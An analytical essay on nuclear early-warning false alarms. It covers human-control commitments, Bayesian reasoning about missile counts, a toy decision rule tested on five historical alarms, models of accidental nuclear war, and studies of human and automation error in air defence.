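Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to an Arms Control Association fact sheet that Jensen and colleagues cite. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

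Government commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States adopted similar wording that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower because it does not mention the information behind the decision. Russia's published deterrence policy reserves the decision for the Russian President, but it also leaves open how much of the warning process software may handle.

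American legislation has followed a similar course. A 2023 bill, which Bläsius discusses in his book, would have banned federal spending on autonomous systems able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human action.

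Much less is publicly known about AI in the warning software itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would support nuclear decisions but must never make them. He did not say which programs, if any, used learned classifiers. Bläsius and Siekmann write that warning systems increasingly need AI, but they give the most detail about Preview, a project the German armed forces began in 2018 to predict crises and wars from news, trade figures, social media and intelligence. They knew of no connection between Preview and missile warning.

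They do fear an informal connection. Officers in a conference about an alarm might consult such a program, and a forecast of war could make the alarm more credible. But the forecast would be based partly on the same news that had already made the officers nervous, so it would add less evidence than it seemed to.

A promise about the launch decision still allows extensive use of software before that point. Under the American rules of 1977, an assessment of "medium" or "high" was enough to bring the President into a conference. A program that produced such an assessment today could start that process while a person still made the decision to launch. The American, British and French wording about "informing" decisions should cover this case, but it does not specify how much the human in the loop must do, so an officer who had two minutes to read out the program's score might satisfy it.

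## What a missile count proves: the calculation, and one rule run on five false alarms

A commander who hears "probable false alarm" still needs to know how probable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a number. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one real attack for every four false alarms, or a probability of 20 percent. For a missile warning the rule is:

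odds that the warning is real = odds before the count × P(count if attack) ÷ P(count if false alarm)

P(count if attack) is the share of real attacks that would produce such a count, and P(count if false alarm) is the share of false alarms that would. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. If it is above 1, the count makes an attack more likely, and if it is below 1, less likely.

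### A small warning and a large one

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and serious false alarms come twice a year. That makes one real warning and 2,000 false ones in 1,000 years, so the odds that a warning is real are 1 to 2,000 before considering the missile count. Suppose also that ten or fewer missiles appear in 1 percent of attacks and in 80 percent of false alarms. A count of ten or fewer then divides the odds by 80, and a higher count multiplies them by about 5.

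| Assumptions | Ten or fewer missiles | More than ten |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: one attack in 1,000 years, 1% of attacks small | 1 to 160,000 | About 1 to 400 |
| Crisis: one attack in 10 years, 1% of attacks small | 1 to 1,600 | About 1 to 4 |
| Crisis: one attack in 10 years, 30% of attacks small | About 1 to 53 | About 1 to 6 |

In peacetime even the large warning is almost certainly false. The crisis makes every warning a hundred times more credible, because the attack rate is a hundred times higher while the crisis lasts. (A crisis might also produce more false alarms, which would pull the odds back down.)

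Petrov later put the odds that his alarm was real at 50-50. To raise the crisis odds of 1 to 1,600 that high, his other evidence would have had to favour an attack by 1,600 to 1, but the visual check was evidence against one. He must have thought an attack much more likely beforehand than is assumed in this example, or given the count little weight.

The two columns also differ in how much they depend on the assumed share of small attacks. Raising that share from 1 to 30 percent makes the small warning thirty times more credible but hardly changes the large one. The weight of a low count as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on a belief about the enemy's plans, which nobody has measured.

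A little doubt about that belief changes the odds considerably. Suppose planners are 90 percent sure that the enemy follows the old doctrine, under which 1 percent of attacks are small, and think there is a 10 percent chance of a new doctrine, under which 30 percent are. Averaged over the two doctrines, 3.9 percent of attacks would be small, nearly four times the old figure, and the odds that a small warning in the crisis was real would be about 1 to 410. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, discuss this kind of problem for radar and satellite signals. They warn that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is little evidence behind them, and ask how much that should matter when the stakes are so high.

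Even if every attack were massive, a large missile count could multiply the odds of a real attack by at most 5, because one false alarm in five is also large. Marsh wrote that a massive launch strongly indicates a real attack and that a single missile is the hard case. This is true of most sensor errors, but not of computer faults like NORAD's in 1979 and 1980. If half of all serious false alarms were large, a large count would only double the odds.

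### Where the starting odds come from

The calculation needs a false-alarm rate, and that rate depends on which false alarms are counted. NORAD figures that Marsh obtained for 1977 to 1983 show six Threat Assessment Conferences, a little under one a year. In the same years, officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year on possible threats, or 143 on average. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, the starting odds that a warning is real are about 1 to 860 with the first count and 1 to 143,000 with the second.

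Both figures can be correct, the second when officers first meet over a possible threat and the first once they have raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference. But if they raised it partly because the screen showed hundreds of missiles, the starting odds already reflect the missile count, and a program that multiplied those odds by the likelihood ratio would use the same evidence twice.

The published figures are also old. NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Outsiders therefore cannot work out the starting odds for a warning today, though NORAD presumably could.

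The attack rate is a matter of opinion, and people disagree about whether it is safe to assume a low one. Podvig says Soviet false alarms were less dangerous partly because officers expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and so could dismiss a warning that came without one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticizes much the same expectation in the United States, arguing that it has led to complacent training and "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike".

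Podvig has the stronger argument about probability, since a surprise attack in calm times would be very strange. But an enemy who knew that a program almost entirely discounted peacetime warnings would have a reason to attack in peacetime.

### Adding a second sensor

The odds that the large peacetime warning is real are about 1 to 400. If radar reports missiles in 95 percent of real attacks but in only 0.1 percent of false alarms, a radar report of missiles multiplies those odds by 950. The probability that the warning is real then rises to about 70 percent.

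Now suppose that a common source of error, such as a shared computer, makes the radar agree with 5 percent of false alarms. Its report then multiplies the odds by only 19, and the probability of attack is about 4.5 percent. The sensors give the same reports in both cases, and the results differ only because of the assumed rate at which the radar agrees with false alarms, which nobody can measure well. To check that this rate is only one in a thousand, engineers would need thousands of serious false alarms, and NORAD had six in seven years.

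Marsh's estimate for launch under attack depends on this number. She assumed that there is one false alarm a year and that false alarms on the two kinds of sensor are independent. She then calculated the chance that a second false alarm would follow the first within 27 minutes, soon enough to overlap with it and leave three minutes to launch. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so this would happen about once in 19,467 years.

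If 5 percent of those yearly false alarms had a cause that showed up on both sensors, the wait would be 20 years. Even at 0.1 percent, it would be 1,000 years. According to a summary by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, warned in 1987 that a warning system might defeat itself in this way.

A missing radar report is also evidence if the radar is working and the missiles should already have risen above its horizon. In the example, radar misses 5 percent of real attacks and correctly reports nothing in 99.9 percent of false alarms, so a missing report divides the odds of an attack by about 20. For the large crisis warning, odds of 1 to 4 would fall to about 1 to 80.

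NORAD once combined its evidence more crudely. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that it in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. In the example above, a large warning based on that combination has odds of 1 to 4 of being real, so it is false four times out of five.

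In a crisis, NORAD's procedure also counted the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. On paper, international tension and a failed radar could together have produced high confidence even if no missile had been detected. The danger of a precursor attack was a reason for this rule, but sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, and the weight given to an outage should depend on how often that happens.

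### When acting is better than waiting

Even an exact probability would not tell a commander what to do. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × F, and from waiting it is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

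p > F ÷ (F + M)

The losses in the next table are again invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

| Action | F | M | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the bombers' engines | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Fire missiles, with both mistakes equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fire missiles, with a mistaken launch 99 times worse | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The large peacetime warning has about a 0.25 percent chance of being real, which justifies starting the engines and nothing more. If independent radar confirms it, the chance rises to 70 percent, which passes the second threshold but not the third. A program that returned a single verdict would hide the difference between these thresholds. It would be more useful to report the probability and let each commander apply the threshold for the action in question.

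*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* treats the decision as a likelihood ratio test, which sets how strong the evidence must be. If the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 2,000 and the two possible errors are equally bad, the combined evidence must favour an attack by more than 2,000 to 1. A large missile count favours it by 5 to 1 and an independent radar by 950 to 1, so neither is enough alone, but together they give about 4,700 to 1. If a mistaken launch is 99 times worse than the other error, the requirement rises to 198,000 to 1, far more than all the evidence in this example provides.

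Nobody agrees on the losses, and most of the disagreement is about M. M contains only the losses that waiting adds, chiefly the missiles in their silos and perhaps the ability to give an order at all. It leaves out the cities under attack, which are lost whether the country fires or waits, because firing does not stop warheads that are already on their way.

American and Russian generals quoted in Common Dreams (2015) put M low. Like Kimball, they argue that enough forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, and they conclude that the risk of launch on warning "today far exceeds its value". Planners who worry about accurate missiles and a strike on the command centres put M much higher. Someone who thinks that retaliation would only kill more people might put M at zero or below, in which case even a 100 percent probability of attack would not justify firing.

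M also depends on the size of the attack. Podvig, citing an interview with Gennady Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A low count can therefore lower M as well as p, unless those few missiles are aimed at the leadership.

F is less disputed. A mistaken launch would kill enormous numbers of people and probably bring real missiles in return.

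The formula also leaves out deterrence. If the readiness to fire early makes an attack less likely, a high threshold raises the risk of attack even in years without a warning. The generals answer that giving up launch on warning "would not destabilize nuclear deterrence". This dispute is about the attack rate, which cannot be settled by examining a single warning.

Waiting can also bring more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must either alert a decision maker now or wait until she knows more. The signals she receives may be independent or correlated. If radar data will arrive in five minutes and the missiles can still be launched in ten, there is little reason to fire before seeing the data, even if p is already above the threshold. The formula fully applies only at the last moment when a launch is still possible.

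### One rule and five alarms

A missile-count rule takes three lines. This version uses the same dividing line of ten missiles as the calculation above.

```
if count is zero or missing:   verdict = "no verdict"
else if count <= 10:           verdict = "probable false alarm"
else:                          verdict = "possible attack"
```

The first line is for cases like June 1980. The screens showed 2, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records. A program that treated 0 like any other small number would return a verdict on an attack that nobody was reporting.

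| Alarm | Count shown | Verdict | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Disputed: one, dozens or nearly 1,000 | Depends on the count | No predicted impact points |
| November 1979 | 1,400 | Possible attack | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | Probable false alarm for 18 seconds, then possible attack | Sensors showed no launches; displays disagreed |
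| September 1983 | 5 | Probable false alarm | The visual check raised doubt; no missiles landed |
| January 1995 | 1 | Probable false alarm | The predicted path ended outside Russia |

The rule gives the right answer for the two alarms in which a sensor misread something real, sunlight in one and a research rocket in the other. It gives the wrong answer for the two in which a computer generated false reports of missiles. Whether it is right about the fifth, in 1960, depends on which account of that alarm is correct.

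The missile count alone did not show that any of the five alarms was false, not even Petrov's. In 1960, Slemon reportedly doubted the warning because the count was too high, but the rule would have treated that high count as a sign of attack.

### The same rule with two more checks

The obvious repair is to look at the raw sensor data and compare the displays before trusting any count.

```
if sensors are working and raw data show no launch:
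    verdict = "false alarm"
else:
    if displays disagree:  count = missiles in the raw data
    apply the first rule to count
```

When the displays disagree, the program discards their numbers and counts again from the sensors. If the sensors are down, it has no count and gives no verdict.

| Alarm | Raw sensor data | Displays | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Real echoes, from the moon | No known disagreement | Still depends on the count |
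| November 1979 | No attack | Agreed | False alarm |
| 3 June 1980 | No launches | Disagreed | False alarm |
| September 1983 | Five apparent launches | Not known | Probable false alarm |
| January 1995 | One real rocket | Not known | Probable false alarm |

The program now judges four of the five alarms correctly. The improvement came entirely from the sensor check, because comparing the displays changed no verdict. The displays agreed in 1979, and in June 1980 the sensor data had already determined the verdict.

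For 1983 and 1995, the program's verdict still depends entirely on the low missile count. If the sunlight over Montana had looked like fifty missiles instead of five, the raw data would have shown fifty launches and the program would have returned "possible attack". A second, independent sensor could catch such an error, but Petrov did not have one.

The program leaves the October 1960 alarm unresolved because it doesn't check for impact points. Adding that check would be easy and would bring the score to five out of five, but it would also fit the rule to a case whose answer is already known.

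### What five false alarms cannot measure

A program that always answered "false alarm" would also score five out of five. The five cases contain no real attack, so they cannot show how often any rule would miss one.

The five cases are not much better for measuring how often the rule gets false alarms wrong. Even if it judged all five correctly, it could still be wrong about up to 45 percent of false alarms, at 95 percent confidence. The five are also famous, and alarms become famous because they are frightening, so the sample probably includes too many that showed hundreds of missiles.

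These cases also don't support a dividing line of ten missiles in particular, because any line from 5 to 199 gives the same verdicts on the four alarms with agreed counts. They provide no evidence on whether 30 missiles should count as a small attack.

Inventing some attacks at least shows how the improved program could fail.

| Invented attack | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 300 missiles, with all sensors working | Possible attack |
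| 8 missiles aimed at the leadership and the radars | Probable false alarm |
| 40 cruise missiles that pilots report but missile-warning sensors cannot detect | False alarm |
| 300 missiles after sabotage has shut down the sensors and disrupted the displays | No verdict |

The program recognises one attack in four, but neither that score nor the five out of five on false alarms measures its accuracy, because both depend on which cases were chosen. Adding ten variations on the first row would make the program look excellent. The cruise missile case is the most instructive, because the sensor check that fixed the rule for 1979 and 1980 causes the mistake there.

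### Models of accidental nuclear war

Marsh reviewed several early estimates of how often a false alarm would lead to a launch, two of which assumed that machines would make most of the decisions. Bernard Bereanu treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as four linked parts, in which one alarm could set off the rest. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed retaliation if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh objected that people judge the data at every step, and she counted only the far rarer false alarms that led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

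Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models as a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail. In their model, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to raise it to the conference that includes the President, and the leaders have to decide to fire. The computer drew a value for each step from a range of plausible figures and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. They used the same false alarm figures for 1977 to 1983 as Marsh.

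| Model | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, launch on warning | Shortest average wait for a mistaken launch, if the President chooses to fire | 1 year |
| Marsh, launch under attack | Average wait for independent false alarms on two kinds of sensor | 19,467 years |
| Martin Hellman, as Barrett and colleagues report it | US–Russian nuclear war from any cause | About 1% a year |
| Barrett and colleagues | An American or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9% a year, mean 2% |
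| Barrett and colleagues, if leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis | The same | Median 0.3% a year, mean 1% |

Hellman's figure and Barrett and colleagues' median measure different things, so it isn't reassuring that they are close. If false alarms alone bring a risk of 0.9 percent a year, the risk from all causes should be higher. The range matters more than the median, because the 90 percent interval for the main estimate runs from 0.02 to 7 percent a year, a 350-fold difference.

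The historical record doesn't narrow the estimate much. The model covers 1975 to 2012, and neither country launched a nuclear strike in those 37 years. The chance of that would be 47 percent if the annual risk were 2 percent, and 99 percent if it were 0.02 percent. Barrett and colleagues calculate that such a record rules out only annual risks above about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The weakest input is the chance that leaders would fire once a false alarm reached them. Barrett and colleagues had almost no cases, so they first treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the occasions when nobody fired. After n such occasions, the average probability is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They knew of one, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which would give one in three.

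But Podvig doubts that the alarm of 1995 reached Yeltsin in time for any decision. If he is right, n is zero and the average rises to one in two. Evidence that the 1995 alarm was less dangerous than people thought would then make the next alarm look more dangerous. The average reflects how little anyone knows and is not a finding about presidents. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends.

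In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents, but declined to calculate a probability. They would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and they point out that experts disagree about whether any incident since 1945 came close at all.

The models can still help in judging a warning, because a mistaken Russian launch would be a real attack on the United States. If Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2 percent a year is split equally between the two countries, each faces a mistaken attack about once a century, ten times the rate in the peacetime example. The starting odds would rise from 1:2,000 to 1:200, and the odds that the large warning is real would rise from about 1:400 to about 1:40. Improvements in Russia's warning system would therefore give American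 officers more reason to doubt their own alarms.

The fault tree has no branch for the number of missiles reported, so it cannot show how useful a missile-count rule would be. It does account for how quickly officers resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that an unresolved alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when officers may treat it as a sign of attack. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and have w minutes before they must decide, the chance that it is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y).

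If officers have four minutes to decide and take an average of two to resolve an alarm (both figures are invented), the chance that they run out of time is 13.5 percent. Moving the submarines away to give them eight minutes would cut it to 1.8 percent, as would software that halved the average time they need. In the full model, keeping both countries' submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

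The formula treats an alarm as resolved once officers decide it is false, and doesn't account for the chance that they are wrong. Its smooth curve is also an assumption. Barrett and colleagues say they based it mainly on mathematical reasoning and would like to check it against records of how long officers take to decide.

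## How well people judge warnings in minutes

The record of nuclear alarms gives little support to the belief, which many people take from Petrov's story, that human judgement is the dependable safeguard against a false warning. Nobody fired a missile in response to any of the known alarms, but all of them were false, so they provide no evidence of whether officers, or the missile-count rule, would recognise a real attack. Most also came in peacetime, when doubt is easier. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that mental shortcuts do particular harm in crises, when information is incomplete and the stakes are highest.

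The record is also selective, because if an alarm had led to nuclear war, historians might not have survived to record it.

Conventional air defence provides some of the missing evidence. Its crews also have minutes or seconds to judge a warning, but some of their warnings are of real attacks, and investigators can establish afterwards whether the crews were right.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

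In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew never fired back, and 37 sailors died. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that new rules after the attack stressed that American commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

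The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to that airfield. Early in the flight, a crew member picked up a type of identification signal that Iranian F-14s used, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had to adjust the equipment's range by hand and had set it to the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

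The ship detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. He knew about it for roughly the last four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. In the last 20 to 30 seconds, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship.

The ship's tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, and the screen of the man who reported that it was descending would have shown the same. The senior air-defence officer's console would have shown it too, but he passed the report to the captain without looking. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" his crew. Three others supported the report, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not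 fit.

The admirals and generals who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had answered no warnings and could have attacked from its true height. A program would have read the altitude correctly, but the altitude alone would not have proved the aircraft harmless. Iranian military aircraft had also flown along civilian routes and used civilian signals, so a program that relied on those signs could have mistaken a military aircraft for a civilian one.

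Experience may have misled the crew too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These figures cover only aircraft that crews chose to challenge, so they don't show how common airliners were. A classifier trained on the same records could have learned that a suspicious aircraft is almost never an airliner.

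### Forty-five seconds near Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and it expected a counterattack. No cruise missiles came that night, but an Iranian general said afterwards that the air-defence network had reported incoming ones several times.

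The timetable comes from the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), which gives a margin of error of three seconds for each time.

| Seconds after detection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detects a target |
| 25 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 45 | He fires a missile without having received a reply |
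| 63 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 75 | He fires a second missile |

Iran's rules required an operator who could not reach the centre to hold fire. This was a sensible default, since an operator could not treat the lack of a reply as permission to launch, but it depended on the operator obeying it.

The crew had moved the launcher but had not realigned it with north. One Iranian report gives the error as 107 degrees, and Iran's final report gives it as 105. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, where the airport was, but the display showed it to the south-west, in the direction of Iraq, where the crew expected an attack to come from.

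The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) points out that the misalignment should not have changed the target's apparent speed or whether it appeared to be climbing. The airliner was also sending normal identification signals, though the launcher's Russian equipment may have been unable to read them.

Bläsius and Siekmann thought a machine might have avoided this mistake by checking the size of the radar echo and the flight plans. Either check might have failed. The Canadian experts did not know whether this launcher gave its operator a usable measure of echo size. A flight-plan check would have needed the correct direction. A program that searched for an airliner at the position shown on the display would have found none, and might then have rated the target as more likely to be hostile.

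Checking the launcher itself could have worked better. Nine other flights had left the airport earlier that day. If the launcher tracked any of them while it was misaligned, they would have appeared in the wrong place too, and a program that compared their tracks with air traffic data could have detected the error. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would have left little chance to track the earlier flights. The Canadian analysts find it hard to believe that the launcher was on standby during a night of high alert.

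The operator's reasoning is less well documented than the *Vincennes* crew's. Iran has not given outsiders access to the launcher's recorders, and its final report left out most of the military's conduct. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict the claim that he mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission. It put much of the blame on his superiors, who had placed missile launchers on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open.

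### Patriot and the trusted machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted it when it misidentified aircraft as missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, counts 11 engagements by American units. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. It shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

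Patriot very rarely shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so Patriot made this mistake roughly once every 20,000 sorties. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so its two errors made up 18 percent of its engagements. The base rate of real attacks is even lower for nuclear warnings.

The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to approve every shot, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The equipment for identifying those aircraft also performed poorly, and some batteries had weak communication links even to their own headquarters. The crews therefore had little independent evidence for checking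 what the system showed them.

Hawley traces the problem back many years. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and an Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for people with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

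Hawley calls the crews' behaviour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. But he warns against blaming them too much, because they did what they had been trained to do.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a laboratory. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to alert them, participants who had it missed more events than those without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments were completely accurate and contradicted it.

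In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence. They had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described also affected how much people relied on the advice.

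The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the results do not predict how often a trained warning officer would follow a wrong verdict. They do suggest that a short course on AI could make that mistake more common. Patriot crews had far more practice than any of these participants, but mostly at trusting the system.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied the last person in the chain with *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant is the American president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons on US nuclear policy* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes.

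A *Guardian* reporter who tried the simulation described it in more detail in an article republished as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that confidence was high. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide beside him said nothing. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, published by IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works, reports that the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

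According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. In CISAC's summary of a Stanford talk, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), Weiner said the results "call into question" whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes.

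Her conclusion is mainly about how people respond to a warning, and less about whether they can detect a false one. Participants hear a confidence level but do not examine sensor data, which is probably close to a real president's position. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles would have been a reason to believe this warning, which reported 299.

The options people are given also affect what they choose. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people in experiments choose "no launch" when it is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. The same effect might occur lower in the chain of command. An American warning team that cannot tell whether an attack is real might report "medium" confidence for lack of a better answer, and under the 1977 rules that was enough to involve the President.

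A person's horror of mass killing might not prevent a launch if the evidence seemed convincing, although some people hope it would. Petrov did not want to be responsible for a war, but others may be less reluctant. Scientific American describes a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked people about a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 percent still approved if it would kill two million. Survey answers have no real consequences, but these results make it unwise to count on everyone sharing Petrov's reluctance.

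### Experts against simple formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons, mostly about health and behaviour, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent.

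Researchers had usually fitted these formulas to data on many people whose outcomes they knew. Nobody can do that for nuclear attacks, so the results do not carry over directly.

Two other findings slightly weaken this objection. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made of 861 patients, rather than to the correct diagnoses. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied the same reasoning every time. In 1979 Robyn Dawes reported that formulas that gave every factor equal weight also predicted well. A warning program might therefore not need data from past attacks. Experienced officers could judge several hundred simulated alarms, and the program could learn to apply their reasoning more consistently than they do.

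But Goldberg and Dawes still needed known outcomes to find out that their formulas worked. Equal weights also require someone to know whether each factor makes the outcome more or less likely, and a program that has this backwards will be consistently wrong. A patient's symptoms usually point one way, but a huge missile count can indicate an attack or, as in June 1980, a faulty chip.

### People and rules compared

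| | People | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, or 45 seconds in the case of Flight 752 | Almost instant once the data arrive |
| Consistency | Varies with fatigue, training and recent events | Same answer to the same data, including the same mistake |
| Political context | Can think of a relevant fact nobody prepared, but may see what they expect | Uses only what someone has entered |
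| Unforeseen causes | Can doubt a report without knowing its cause | Can return "no verdict" if it has a test for unusual data |
| Accountability | Investigators can question the person | Responsibility is spread among designers and commanders |

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began the research on formulas, saw that people have an advantage over them when something unusual happens. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can correct it. Khrushchev's presence in New York in 1960 was a fact of this kind. But people can also find too many exceptions. On the *Vincennes*, the holiday warning and the recent arrival of F-14s seemed to be equally useful facts, but they made the wrong answer more convincing.

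A person's ability to doubt a warning without being able to explain it is harder to replace. Petrov reported a malfunction before anyone knew that sunlight had caused the alarm. A program could also withhold judgment when data look strange, but someone would have to define "strange" in advance, and a real attack would probably look strange too.

Accountability did not work well in either of the airliner cases. General Crist gave the *Vincennes* air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information. Admiral Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. In the Flight 752 case, the Canadian government accused Iran of using a few junior scapegoats to shield senior officials. Investigators can question a person at the console, but the people who designed the system can also shift blame onto that person.

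### When a second opinion counts

Many governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. If a program reports an attack and an officer has three minutes to confirm it, the value of that confirmation depends on how often the officer would also confirm a false report. The next table uses invented numbers and starts from a 20 percent chance that the program's report is right.

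| Officer | Confirms false reports | Confirms true reports | Chance of a real attack after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always agrees | 80% | 99% | 24% |
| Checks separate sensor data | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Rejects nine in ten, whatever the data | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The first officer adds almost no information, yet a commander who hears that both the program and a person have reported an attack may feel much more certain. This is a common-cause error, because the officer's judgement mostly copies the program's output. The third officer shows why telling people to be sceptical isn't enough. He rejects most false alarms, but he rejects real attacks just as often, so his "yes" is no evidence that an attack is real.

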